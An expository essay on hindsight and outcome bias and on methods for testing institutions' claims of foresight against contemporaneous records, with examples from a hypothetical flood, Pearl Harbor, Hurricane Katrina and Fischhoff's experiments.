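# Hindsight and Claims of Foresight in Institutional Incident Accounts

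## Claims of foresight and the records that can test them

When something goes badly or surprisingly wrong, the institution responsible usually has to explain itself. An incident account is a retrospective description of a failure or surprise by an institution involved in it. It may be a post-mortem (an engineering report on what failed and why), an executive's testimony before a legislature, an official history or a short press statement. Intelligence agencies, companies, regulators and, more recently, AI developers all produce incident accounts. Most include a passage, sometimes only a sentence, on what the institution knew beforehand.

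Readers use that passage to decide whom to blame and whom to trust next time. They can check it against the contemporaneous record, which is the emails, risk assessments, logs and other documents that people in the institution made before they knew the outcome. Drift is the difference between what this record shows and what a later account claims the institution knew. It can be as small as one word, such as "expected" in the account where a memo had "possible".

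Whoever writes an incident account has outcome knowledge, which means they know how things turned out while judging what anyone could have known before. This is unavoidable because they are writing after the incident, but it distorts their judgement.

### The three parts of hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to overestimate how far they or others predicted it or could have predicted it. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of a field that had produced more than 800 papers, gives the example of a voter who in August 2008 thinks Barack Obama has about a 60% chance of winning the presidency. After Obama wins in November, the voter can no longer recover that earlier uncertainty and concludes that Obama's chances in August were at least 80%.

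The voter in that example could be making any of three separate errors. The first is what psychologists call memory distortion ("I said it would happen"), in which the voter sincerely misremembers the earlier estimate as 80%. It is the easiest to catch because the recollection can be compared with the earlier estimate. The second is inevitability ("It had to happen"), a belief about the world. The voter may correctly remember saying 60% and still believe that, given the state of the economy, no other result was possible. The third is foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), a belief about oneself. Here the voter believes they had, or could have had, the knowledge to see the result coming.

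The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, whose 1975 paper opened the field, did not separate inevitability from foreseeability. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) recount in *Hindsight Bias* that he used "creeping determinism" for the tendency to see outcomes afterwards as more inevitable or foreseeable than they had seemed beforehand. They add that people seem not to notice their judgements changing, and that this justified the word "bias".

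Researchers still disagree about how the three parts of hindsight bias fit together. Roese and Vohs arrange them in levels, with memory at the bottom and foreseeability at the top, so that people who believe they knew the outcome all along also believe it had to happen. They concede that the evidence for this arrangement is sparse. *How many hindsight biases are there?* (Blank, Nestler and colleagues, 2008) treats the parts as largely separate. In its studies of political elections, memory distortion and impressions of foreseeability were essentially uncorrelated, usually differed in size and sometimes ran in opposite directions.

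For anyone reading an incident account, it matters more that these errors can occur separately than that they build on one another. An author who quotes an old forecast accurately has avoided only memory distortion, and can still describe the failure as inevitable in the next paragraph. Institutions have an advantage over the voter because they keep files, but files help only with memory distortion, and only if somebody reads them.

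### Five kinds of statement

Suppose a river floods a water company's Mill Lane pumping station during an August storm, and a town loses its water supply for four days. The company's account could contain any of five kinds of statement about what it knew. The first three are foresight claims: that the institution predicted the event, warned of it or had identified the risk. People often use these interchangeably, but they need quite different evidence.

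The claim "We predicted it" requires the most evidence. The company might write, "In March our engineers predicted that Mill Lane would flood this summer." For that to be true, there must be a document from before the storm in which people who can fairly speak for the company stated that the flood would happen, not merely that it might. The prediction should also be narrow enough that a dry summer would have proved the engineers wrong. How much credit they deserve depends on the base rate, meaning how often events of this kind happen, whether or not anyone warned of them. If Mill Lane floods two summers in three, the prediction took little skill. Credit also depends on how many false alarms the engineers raised, meaning warnings of events that did not happen. An engineer who had forecast a flood every month since 2015 would have been right this August too, but would deserve little credit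 after so many false alarms.

If an account says "We warned the town council in May that Mill Lane could flood," the evidence has to show who received the warning, when, and in what words, and whether those words would have made the danger clear to that reader. A warning need not be a prediction, because people can honestly warn of something they think unlikely. This makes it easy for writers to change "we warned that it could" to "we predicted that it would" in later drafts without any new document to support the change.

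The easiest foresight claim to support is that a risk "had been identified", as in "Flooding at pumping stations had been identified as a risk in our 2019 register." An entry in the 2019 register makes this true. But a large utility's register might have hundreds of entries, and one about flooding is no evidence that anybody thought a flood likely or did anything about it. The passive wording also omits who identified the risk and whom they told. Such a statement can be accurate and still leave the public believing that the company foresaw the flood.

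A counterfactual detection claim is a statement that a safeguard not in use at the time would have caught the event, such as "The sensors we are now installing would have caught the rising water an hour before it reached the switchgear." Documents from before the storm cannot settle this claim, because it concerns events that never took place. To test it, the company would have to run the sensors on readings from the days before the flood, with settings that nobody had adjusted to fit this flood, and see whether they tripped in time. It would also have to run them on readings from some ordinary months to check for false alarms, because a sensor that trips whenever it rains would have caught the August flood but would be useless in practice.

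The last type is the unforeseeability claim, which states that nobody could reasonably have expected the event. An example is "Nobody could have known that the river would rise so far in August." A single dated memo from one person who did know disproves this claim if it is taken literally. The version that includes "reasonably" is more defensible, but much harder to prove or disprove. Somebody has to find out what the company held in its files, what neighbouring utilities expected and what hydrologists had published, and then decide how much of that a competent company should have put together. Courts face the same task. Roese and Vohs point out that the law of many nations allows a defendant to be judged only on what he or she could reasonably have known at the time.

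### A foresight claim that holds up

It would be a mistake to conclude that claims of foresight are usually hindsight. Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana on the morning of August 29, 2005. The National Weather Service's *Service Assessment* states that the agency's National Hurricane Center predicted about 56 hours before landfall that Katrina would directly affect the central Gulf Coast, including metropolitan New Orleans, as a major hurricane. Readers have good reason to be wary of this account, because the agency was reviewing its own performance after one of the deadliest hurricanes in American history and rated it very highly.

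The claim is nonetheless true and easy to check. Fifty-six hours before landfall was about ten o'clock on Friday evening, so a reader knows which forecast to look up. Later bulletins are consistent with the claim. On Saturday evening, 32 hours before landfall, the center predicted in its public advisory a storm surge of 15 to 20 feet, and locally as high as 25. On Sunday afternoon, it stated in an advisory that some levees in greater New Orleans could be overtopped. Forecasters issued all of this while the storm was still at sea, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. Research on hindsight bias gives readers a reason to check the record from the time, but not to disbelieve a claim that the record supports.

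The Sunday advisory warned of overtopping, which means water running over a levee. Much of the flooding in New Orleans came through floodwalls that broke, so an account that credited the advisory with predicting the breaks would overstate the forecast. The assessment also asserts that the loss of life would have been far greater without the agency's forecasts and outreach. This may well be right, but no advisory can establish it. That would take evidence about who left the coast because of the forecasts and who would have left anyway.

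### Lying, learning and outcome bias

Someone who makes a false claim of foresight may be lying, or may sincerely believe it because of hindsight bias. People do not notice this bias changing their own memories, so sincerity is not evidence of accuracy. Comparing an account with records made at the time can show that a claim is false, but cannot by itself show that the author knew it was false. Showing that the author knew requires evidence about how the account was written, for instance that a colleague sent the author a memo contradicting the claim and the author still kept it in.

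Learning from an event is harder to separate from hindsight bias, because both involve knowing more afterwards than before. Roese and Vohs distinguish them by how the knowledge is used. If a recent X-ray clearly shows a tumour, a physician should use it to treat the patient. But the same physician would be wrong to testify that a colleague should have seen the tumour on an earlier X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye.

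The scientists who forecast the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines made legitimate use of hindsight. Their forecast allowed evacuations that saved thousands of lives, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997). Yet in *Fire and Mud*, a scientific volume on the eruption, members of the forecasting effort wrote that in hindsight they should have worried less about overstating the hazard and more about speeding up preparations to evacuate. "Pinatubo almost overtook us," they added. They used the outcome to advise the next team, without claiming to have known more than they did.

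There is a serious philosophical objection to treating hindsight as an error at all. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that the truth of a hypothesis is often real evidence about what people had reason to believe earlier. Let H be the hypothesis (that Mill Lane would flood, say), and let ES(H) be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the engineers' evidence supported H at the time. On one of his two definitions, a reviewer shows hindsight bias whenever

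P( ES(H) > t | H ) > P( ES(H) > t )

which is to say that the reviewer is more confident that the evidence was strong (above some threshold t) on the supposition that the flood happened than without it. Hedden gives two reasons why this can be rational. Reviewers rarely have all the evidence that the people on the spot had, and since evidence points towards truths more often than away from them, the flood suggests that some of the missing evidence pointed to a flood. And even a reviewer who has everything may have misjudged what it added up to, in which case the flood is a sign of having set the figure too low.

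Both reasons are sound within limits. The first weakens as more of the contemporaneous record becomes available. The flood should raise a reader's suspicions if they have only the press statement, but it adds little once they have read the whole file. Neither reason excuses memory distortion. If an engineer wrote "20%" in March, the flood in August is no reason to remember the estimate as 60%. Hedden calls his defence partial and accepts that people can shift their view further than the outcome warrants, or shift it to protect their self-esteem. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024), a reply to Hedden, argues that psychologists have often recognised his points and designed their studies to account for them, and that ample evidence of a real bias remains. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, makes a similar argument about law, treating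 bad outcomes as possible evidence of bad decisions and asking how much weight a court should give them.

Outcome bias is the error of judging the quality of a decision by its result. It differs from hindsight bias, although both start from knowing the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a physician who went ahead with a bypass operation that kills 8% of the patients who have it. Students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). Their average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, though they read the same odds in both cases. That experiment had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a pre-registered replication with 692 participants, which also found that outcomes affected how people rated decisions.

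The operation also helps to distinguish the two biases, as Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) explain in *Looking back on the London Olympics*. After a patient dies, thinking that the surgeon could have foreseen the death is hindsight bias, while thinking worse of the decision to operate is outcome bias. In their survey on the 2012 Games, each bias was separately related to how people rated the choice of London as host, though the data were correlational. So the water company could reconstruct exactly what its engineers knew in March and still unfairly condemn a sensible decision to put off building a flood wall. Baron and Hershey allow an exception that matters for incident accounts. When outsiders cannot see what the decision maker knew, the outcome is fair evidence about the decision, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead them.

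### Why drift runs both ways

Accounts can drift towards denying foresight as well as claiming it, although the popular name for hindsight bias, the "knew it all along" effect, suggests only the latter. Mark, Boburka and colleagues (2003), in *I couldn't have seen it coming*, had people play a stock market game in which one player's stock rose or fell sharply. Players who took an extreme loss rated it as less foreseeable than their opponents and an observer did. No other outcome produced such a gap. Pezzo and Beckstead, in *The Effects of Disappointment on Hindsight Bias for Real-World Outcomes*, asked 153 students about events in their own lives and also found a smaller bias for bad events than for good ones.

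Other studies found the reverse. Roese and Vohs cite a finding that Israeli supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu showed more hindsight bias than his opponents after his defeat in the 1999 election. One explanation they offer is that people who felt in control of what went wrong tend to say they could not have foreseen it, to avoid blame. Bystanders have no such worry and can take credit for their insight. On this reading, the company that ran Mill Lane should tend to deny that it could have foreseen what happened, while a rival utility or a retired inspector should tend to say they knew all along. This extrapolation from individuals to organisations is plausible.

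The parts of the bias can also move in opposite directions within one person. Blank and Nestler (2006), in *Perceiving events as both inevitable and unforeseeable in hindsight*, surveyed 101 people about Leipzig's failed bid to host the Olympic Games. Those who took the failure personally tended to see it as both inevitable and unforeseeable. These judgments are compatible, because the state of a station's culverts, for example, can make a flood inevitable without anyone being able to know it beforehand.

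Whether an institution overstates or understates its foresight depends partly on the consequences of the claim. An institution that identified a risk looks vigilant, but it looks negligent once someone asks what it did about the risk. The water company might therefore tell its investors that it had identified the risk and tell a court that nobody could have known. Anyone who checks its account only for exaggerated foresight will not notice that it left out the March memo.

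## How to check a claim of foresight against the record

To check a foresight claim, a reader starts with the institution's exact wording, finds the earliest dated document that supports it, and compares the two. The reader then counts the warnings about events that never happened and asks who selected the documents. This order is best because someone who begins by browsing the files will soon find a memo that resembles the event, and may then decide that the claim referred to it.

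### The sentence and the document

Anyone checking a claim should copy it word for word, with the speaker and the date, because institutions often make the same claim in weaker and stronger forms. The water company might state in its press release only that it "had identified the risk" at Mill Lane, while its chief executive tells a radio interviewer "we predicted this".

The next step is to find the earliest document that supports the sentence and establish when someone wrote the relevant words, which may be later than the date on the cover. A register the company opened in 2019 can contain an entry someone added in September, after the flood. Earlier versions of the file, email headers and minutes usually show when the words were written. A witness statement made after the flood, even an honest one, is a recollection and should be treated as part of the account rather than the record.

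The reader can then compare the claim and the document on six points: the event, its probability, the time frame, the author, the recipients and the action that followed. A warning may match a claim on some of these points and not on others, as a document from before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor shows. Japan attacked the American fleet there, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, on December 7, 1941. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) quotes a study that two American commanders, Major General Martin and Rear Admiral Bellinger, wrote in March 1941. The officers thought it possible that a fast Japanese raiding force "might arrive in Hawaiian waters with no prior warning from our intelligence service". Suppose someone now claims that the armed forces predicted Pearl Harbor eight months in advance.

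The event Martin and Bellinger worried about, a sudden raid on the ships and naval installations at Oahu, very closely matches what happened. Many claims of foresight fail this test because the account replaces a different or vaguer event with the one that occurred. For example, an account would do this if it described warnings of instability in the Soviet Union as a prediction of its collapse.

The claim fails on probability because the officers wrote "possible" and "might". Late in 1941 the Navy's war planners still named Thailand, Malaya or the Netherlands East Indies as the most likely targets. The claim also fails on time frame, because the sentence gives no date and would have fitted a raid in 1943 equally well.

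Comparing authors matters because an institution can take credit for a view that it overruled. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) introduces an essay in which Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, gives an example. Several months before the Berlin Wall fell, a CIA analyst drafted a paper arguing that the obstacles to German reunification were no longer strong enough to keep it off the agenda. Colleagues each asked for small changes, and a senior reviewer then removed nearly all of the argument from the key judgments. If the CIA later cited the draft as evidence of its foresight, it would be claiming a view that its reviewers had taken out. Davis also admits that he once delayed a junior analyst's assessment because it contradicted his own view of the country. The CIA published it just in time and won praise for its command of the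 issue. The agency could fairly claim credit for that assessment, but the praise concealed how close it had come to not having one to publish in time.

A warning can also come from within an institution and reach few of its officials. *The underlying causes of strategic surprise in EU foreign policy* (Ikani and Meyer, 2022) describes an EU assessment that anticipated key aspects of the Arab uprisings three years before they began. Few officials received it, and the EU had no established process for dealing with early warnings. The assessment's title, *Worst case scenarios for the Narrower Middle East*, also implied that the events were improbable. The claim that the EU foresaw the uprisings would therefore be partly true of some analysts but false of most decision makers. For this reason, *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020)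 recommends looking closely at who was surprised, in what way, and when.

The recipients' actions are evidence of how seriously they took the warning. If the water company kept its only spare switchgear in the basement at Mill Lane after the March memo, its managers had probably not read the memo or not believed it, though they may have believed it and lacked the money to act. Spending before the event is better evidence of foresight than any memo, because few organisations pay to prepare for something they do not expect at all.

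### Counting the warnings that came to nothing

A document can pass all six comparisons and still have been right by luck. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011), a chapter on how intelligence agencies can learn from experience, warns against crediting investment advisers with predicting a market crash without knowing how many other crashes they predicted. Davis, for example, twice won recognition for predicting a military coup, but his later predictions of when the soldiers would hand power to elected civilians were wrong by twelve years in one case and more than twenty in the other.

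In a hypothetical example, a firm's engineers can think of 2,000 different ways its systems could fail, and they have written risk notes on 400 of them, one note for each. Eight failures occur during the year, and six of them had a note written beforehand. The chief executive announces, "We had warned of 75% of these failures."

| | Occurred | Did not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk note | 6 | 394 | 400 |
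| No risk note | 2 | 1,598 | 1,600 |
| Total | 8 | 1,992 | 2,000 |

The announcement is true, since six is 75% of eight. But nobody could have used that figure in January, because the eight failures had not yet happened. The firm had 400 notes in January, and six of them, or 1.5%, came true.

That figure is low, but it is well above the base rate of 0.4% (eight of 2,000 conceivable failures occurred). A failure with a note was nearly four times as likely to occur as the average one, and twelve times as likely as one without a note (0.125%). If the engineers had chosen their 400 subjects at random, they could have expected to cover 1.6 of the eight failures, and would have covered six or more about once in 800 attempts, provided that the failures were unconnected. The notes therefore contained information about where the firm was weak.

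The notes were still not predictions, because a reader who took each one as a forecast that the failure would happen would have been wrong 394 times out of 400. The 75% does not prove any skill by itself either, because the firm could have expected the same percentage from 1,500 notes on subjects chosen at random.

McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, recommends a method of scoring that separates skill from the mere readiness to warn. It grew out of military work on detecting aircraft by radar. The hit rate is the proportion of real events for which there was a warning, here 75%. The false alarm rate is the proportion of non-events for which there was one, here 394 out of 1,992, or 19.8%. Skill is the distance between them:

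d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the firm, d′ is about 1.5. For notes chosen by lottery it is around zero, however many there are. A more nervous firm with equally good engineers would write more notes, which would raise both rates and leave d′ roughly where it was.

Even excellent detectors raise mostly false alarms when the event is rare. McClelland imagines a company in which 2% of employees use drugs. Its test identifies 95% of the users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 employees, it flags 19 users and 49 non-users, so only 28% of the people it flags use drugs. Similarly, the firm's 394 notes that came to nothing don't show that its engineers were careless.

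Some of the 394 may have been successes. As the National Research Council points out, a prediction can make itself false by causing people to act. If the firm read 50 of the notes and repaired the faults, any failures it prevented would appear in the table as false alarms. Notes that led to a repair need a separate count. Few organisations list everything that might go wrong, so in most real cases nobody can supply the figure of 2,000. The number of warnings is easier to find, and it at least lets a reader work out how many came true.

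### Signals, noise and the value of a warning

Before the failures, the six notes that came true looked much like the other 394. Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the 1941 attack, *Pearl Harbor* (1962), centers on this difficulty. According to the publisher's description, American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and officials in Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves, yet the attack surprised them. Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. In a passage reproduced on a University of North Carolina course page, *Organizational Culture; PROs and CONs* (2021), she observes that the two are far easier to tell apart after the event, and that beforehand a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

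For example, American listening stations intercepted no radio traffic from the Japanese carriers from November 27 on. The Office of Naval Intelligence concluded that the ships were in their home ports, but a fleet hiding on its way to attack would have been just as quiet. According to Blum and Paté-Cornell, analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines made matters worse by reporting that there was no indication of any fleet movement. They may have meant that they could not tell whether the fleet had moved, but a reader could easily conclude that it had not.

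A single telling document released on its own is poor evidence of what people knew, because someone has already removed the irrelevant material that surrounded it. A reader should ask for everything else that reached the same desk in the same week, and judge whether the document would have stood out. Wohlstetter's later essay *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* examines both what people knew before each crisis and what they could have known. A memo in the files is better evidence of what they could have known than of what they knew.

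One objection to this counting is that it holds warnings to the wrong standard. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article on military planning, treats warning as a structured process of analysis rather than an attempt to predict specific events, and urges leaders to make plans that work with ambiguous warning. The firm's notes illustrate the objection. Suppose that each failure costs $1 million and an inspection that would prevent it costs $5,000. Inspecting a system with a note prevents an average loss of $15,000 (1.5% of $1 million), which is more than the inspection costs. Without a note, the average loss prevented is only $1,250, which is less than the cost. It therefore makes sense for the firm to act on all 400 notes, even though each one is probably a false alarm.

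Blum and Paté-Cornell applied the same reasoning to Pearl Harbor. They modelled an analyst who, every twelve hours from November 27, used the carriers' continuing radio silence to update the probabilities of their possible destinations. Their reconstruction of American beliefs started with an 85.5% probability that the target was Manila Bay in the Philippines and a 9.5% probability that it was Oahu. By December 6, the model still gave only a 2.5% probability of an attack on Oahu within the next seven days. It nonetheless recommended an alert for Oahu on December 2, when that probability was even lower, because an attack without warning would have done far more harm than an alert.

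The result depends mainly on how much worse a missed attack would be than a needless alert. The authors set the ratio at 100,000 to one, which, leaving timing aside, makes an alert worthwhile at any probability above one in 100,000. They found no documents from the time to support this ratio, which they say rests on their own "sense of history", and they call the whole exercise illustrative. They also already knew where the carriers had gone when they built the model. The model supports the principle that a minor precaution against a catastrophe can be right even at very low odds. It is weak evidence that a competent analyst in 1941 would have raised the alarm, and the authors conclude that an analyst using their method would not have thought the attack likely.

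The objection therefore justifies giving warnings, but not claiming to have predicted the incident. An institution is entitled to say that it gave a useful warning of an unlikely event.

False alarms can also cause serious harm. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American warship USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but had not judged it hostile. Fourteen months later the crew of another American ship, USS Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the earlier miss probably made commanders in the Persian Gulf more willing to risk false alarms. He offers no direct evidence about those commanders, but experiments show that people change their threshold for raising an alarm when the consequences of misses and false alarms change. An inquiry that counts only missed warnings can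 also make an institution more willing to risk false alarms.

### When the account changes the probability

If someone wrote down a probability at the time, the drift is easy to measure. Suppose an engineer at the water company recorded in March that there was a 20% chance of a flood at Mill Lane that summer. After the flood, the company's account implies that the engineer had put it at 70%. The shift is 50 percentage points. The largest possible shift was 80 points, from 20% to certainty, so the account has moved the estimate by 62.5% of the distance available:

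(70 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.625

Stating the shift as a proportion accounts for estimates that have little room to move. An engineer who had recorded 90% could have exaggerated by at most 10 points.

The change also improves the engineer's apparent accuracy. A common measure is the squared error, which for an event that happened is (1 − p)², where p is the stated probability and lower is better. The recorded estimate of 20% scores 0.64, and the implied estimate of 70% scores 0.09. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so the change turns an estimate worse than that benchmark into one much better than it. The 0.64 does not show that the engineer was incompetent, because events with a 20% probability should happen one time in five. Judging the engineer's skill would require a series of estimates.

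In practice, though, institutional records and incident accounts seldom give a numerical probability, and words are a poor substitute because people interpret them differently. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, cite research in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 30% to 80%. They also quote a 2006 forecast by the private intelligence company Stratfor that an Iranian cleric had "a fair chance" of winning a seat in the country's Assembly of Experts. They expect that a forecaster would remember this phrase as meaning a high probability if the cleric won and a low one if he lost. They did not test this, but the risk is reason enough not to let whoever wrote a warning explain afterwards what it meant.

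Their alternative is to have several readers write down the probability they think the original document conveys, leaving aside their own opinions. Separate raters, who see neither the document nor those figures, decide whether the predicted event occurred. Lehner and colleagues tried this on 237 forecasts from 14 documents about international politics. Three people read every document, and their figures agreed reasonably well (a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Pairs of raters who both gave a definite answer agreed 79% of the time. The raters' answers settled 187 of the forecasts. On average, readers had inferred a probability of 74% for the events that happened and 52% for those that did not.

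The method did not work for some forecasts. Three readers estimated how likely one document made it that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. They answered 70%, 30% and 50%, and the raters disagreed about whether Turkey had done so, so no one can say whether the forecast was right. The readers also assigned their probabilities to 11 of the 14 documents after the forecast periods had ended, so hindsight may have influenced their reading. Anyone who checks an incident account this way should look for readers who do not know the outcome, and remove names and places if necessary. The method is practical on a larger scale. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) had experienced analysts infer probabilities for 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports.

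Without a recorded probability, a reader can still establish that a named person had thought of the event by a certain date and had told certain people. If the recorded wording is "likely", a panel of readers can supply a range of probabilities for it, and the reader can check whether the account's wording falls outside that range. But calculating an exact shift or squared error from such wording would be false precision. The word "could" does not support a range, since it fits any probability above zero. McClelland searched several years of unclassified National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the American intelligence agencies. Each contained a page that set out an agreed scale of probability words, but the text rarely used them and relied much more on vague words like "could". Such wording cannot establish whether an agency predicted a danger or underestimated it.

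### Who selected the documents

All these comparisons depend on documents that the institution usually holds and can choose whether to release. A selective release can mislead even if every document in it is genuine. If the firm in the example publishes its six successful notes and withholds the other 394, a journalist can confirm that each of the six is authentic and predates the failure, but cannot discover that they make up only 1.5% of the notes. If the firm were sued over one of the two failures without a note, it could release the empty file and withhold the six notes that show how much its engineers knew about similar faults.

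Selection can happen without intent to deceive. An employee who searches the archive in September for "Mill Lane" and "flood" will find the memos that match the disaster but miss those about fires, burst mains or other pumping stations. Readers should therefore ask who ran the search, what terms and dates they used, how many documents it returned and who decided what to leave out. It also helps to request documents by a rule unrelated to the outcome, such as every risk memo from March or everything the same engineer wrote that year.

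Institutions can have good reasons to withhold records. The National Research Council lists secrecy among the barriers to judging intelligence agencies, because an open examination may reveal their sources and uncertainties. In such cases an independent reviewer with full access can count the warnings and publish only the totals. According to Ikani and Meyer, EU institutions have hardly ever commissioned genuinely independent inquiries into strategic surprises and have relied on limited internal reviews. Much of what is known about the EU's early paper on the Middle East comes from a study whose co-author once headed analysis at the EU's civilian intelligence centre. He was well placed to understand how officials handled the paper, but he also had a professional stake in how people judged such work. Readers still need to know how many other worst-case papers EU analysts wrote in those years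 and how many came true.

When the rest of the file is closed, the conclusion has to be narrower. McClelland sets a good example by noting that he searched only unclassified estimates, and that the classified versions may have used the probability words he failed to find. Similarly, someone who has seen only the March memo can confirm that an engineer at the water company warned in March of a flood, but cannot tell whether the company's engineers were good at predicting floods.

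## What knowing the outcome does to memory, judgement and written accounts

When an institution's files are closed or incomplete, readers have to rely on what the people involved remember expecting. Psychologists began testing such memories in the early 1970s and found that learning an outcome changes what people remember predicting and how likely they think the outcome was. Later researchers looked for the same change in written articles, with mixed results.

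### Nixon's trips and the Gurkha war

In 1972, shortly before President Richard Nixon visited Peking and Moscow, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probabilities of possible results of the trips. *Hindsight* (Fischhoff, 1974) gives as examples a meeting with Chairman Mao, a visit to Lenin's tomb and an announcement that the trips had succeeded. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, reports in a chapter that the CIA (1999) published that 119 participants considered 15 possible results for each trip, without being told that they would later have to recall their answers. After the trips, the researchers asked them to recall their estimates as accurately as they could, and then to indicate which events they believed had happened.

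After three to six months, 84% of the participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. They also remembered giving lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened, though this effect was weaker. Both effects were smaller when the researchers asked after only two weeks. The 84% figure does not measure how far memories shifted, so someone whose remembered estimates were two points too high counts the same as someone whose remembered estimates were forty points too high.

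The participants also forgot how often they had been wrong. Many events that they had originally called very unlikely or impossible did happen in 1972. Yet a few months later, Fischhoff found almost no events that they believed had occurred and remembered rating as unlikely.

Fischhoff's best-known experiment, published in 1975, tested judgement rather than memory. Participants read a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage included facts that favoured each side. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited their raiding tactics, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains. One group of 20 people read only this passage. Four other groups of 20 also read a sentence giving the result, which was different for each group: a British victory, a Gurkha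 victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. The British won, so three of the four groups read a false ending. All five groups then estimated how likely each of the four results had been.

People who did not know the result gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2%. Reading of a Gurkha victory, which never happened, raised the estimated chance of one from 21.3% to 38.4%. Heuer reports that across six such experiments, with 547 people and 2,188 estimates, an outcome seemed about twice as likely to people who believed it had occurred. False endings had this effect too, so participants cannot merely have been recognising which side the facts had favoured. Fischhoff notes, however, that they almost never gave the reported outcome a probability of 100%.

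He then asked some new participants to answer as they would have if they had not known the result, and others to predict the answers of people who did not know it. Neither instruction made much difference. Hedden's defence of hindsight applies less to these variations, because it relies partly on reviewers lacking some of the original evidence, and these participants had read the same passage as the people whose answers they were trying to predict. In another experiment that Heuer describes, researchers explained the bias to participants and told them to compensate for it, but they still could not.

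### Later repetitions

Researchers have since found hindsight bias in children and adults, in experts and novices, and in fields from medical diagnosis to football, according to *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018), a dissertation that includes several co-authored papers. One of these papers calls the bias one of the most robust cognitive biases, citing two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) from 1991 and 2004. It is therefore well established that people generally show the bias, but its size in a particular case is much less predictable because it depends on how plausible the outcome seems and how easily people can explain it.

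The dissertation also contains a recent experiment that follows the pattern of the Gurkha study. Fifty-six people read invented newspaper articles about a dam in the Spanish Pyrenees. Those who knew nothing of a collapse put its probability at 6.1% on average. Those who had read that the dam collapsed put it at 15.6%, although the researchers had urged them to ignore the collapse. The second estimate was more than double the first, much as in Fischhoff's work, but the difference was less than ten percentage points and the collapse still seemed unlikely. People who knew of the collapse also rated it as more inevitable and slightly more foreseeable, though the difference in foreseeability was not statistically significant.

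### How a new fact changes an old estimate

Researchers usually attribute these results to three mental processes. The water company's engineer, who in March estimated a 20% chance that the Mill Lane pumping station would flood, can serve as an example of all three.

When the engineer hears about the flood in August, she immediately connects it with what she already knows about the station. Roese and Vohs call this knowledge updating. New information brings compatible memories to mind and strengthens them, while incompatible ones are not recalled. The engineer thinks of the blocked culvert and the low wall beside the river, but not of the thirty summers in which the station stayed dry. In a 2005 study that Roese and Vohs describe, people learned that a company's stock had risen or fallen and then recorded the thoughts that came to mind about it. Their thoughts mostly fitted the result.

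The second process begins when somebody asks the engineer what she expected in March. If she remembers the figure of 20%, she can report it. Otherwise she can only reconstruct it from her present understanding of the station, which now includes the flood. She may realise that she knew less in March and lower her answer. Fischhoff suggests that people who do this stay anchored to what they now know and so adjust too little. This fits the finding that memories of the Nixon estimates were worse after several months, when fewer people could have remembered the original numbers.

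Explaining why the station flooded affects the engineer's feeling that the flood had to happen more than it affects her memory of a number. She looks for causes of a flood and gives those she finds more weight than the facts that pointed to a dry summer. Roese and Vohs add that the better the resulting story, the greater the bias. They cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people looking ahead can appreciate how many causes might combine to produce many different results, but people looking back concentrate on the one result that occurred and trace it to a few causes, which leaves little room for chance.

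Participants in the Gurkha experiment also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, and their ratings provide some evidence for this account. People who did not know the result attached little importance to the British troops' suffering from extremes of heat and cold, while people who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it the most relevant fact. Participants whom Fischhoff told about a Gurkha victory and then asked to disregard it thought they would have seen the importance of the climate without knowing the result.

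Fischhoff could not say whether people first feel that an event was inevitable and then rearrange the facts to match, or first fit the event into what they know and then find that it looks inevitable. He thought both could happen. According to later work, explanation plays a large part in hindsight bias, since people who cannot make sense of an outcome tend not to show the bias. A surprising outcome can therefore reduce the bias if it remains puzzling and increase it once somebody has found a convincing cause.

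This may be why the bias sometimes takes time to appear. Von der Beck describes a study of the O. J. Simpson murder trial in which people's recollections of how likely an acquittal had been showed no distortion two days after the verdict. A week after the trial, the same people thought an acquittal had been significantly more likely. The researchers did not record what news the participants followed in between, so the change could have come from press coverage, their own reflection or forgetting.

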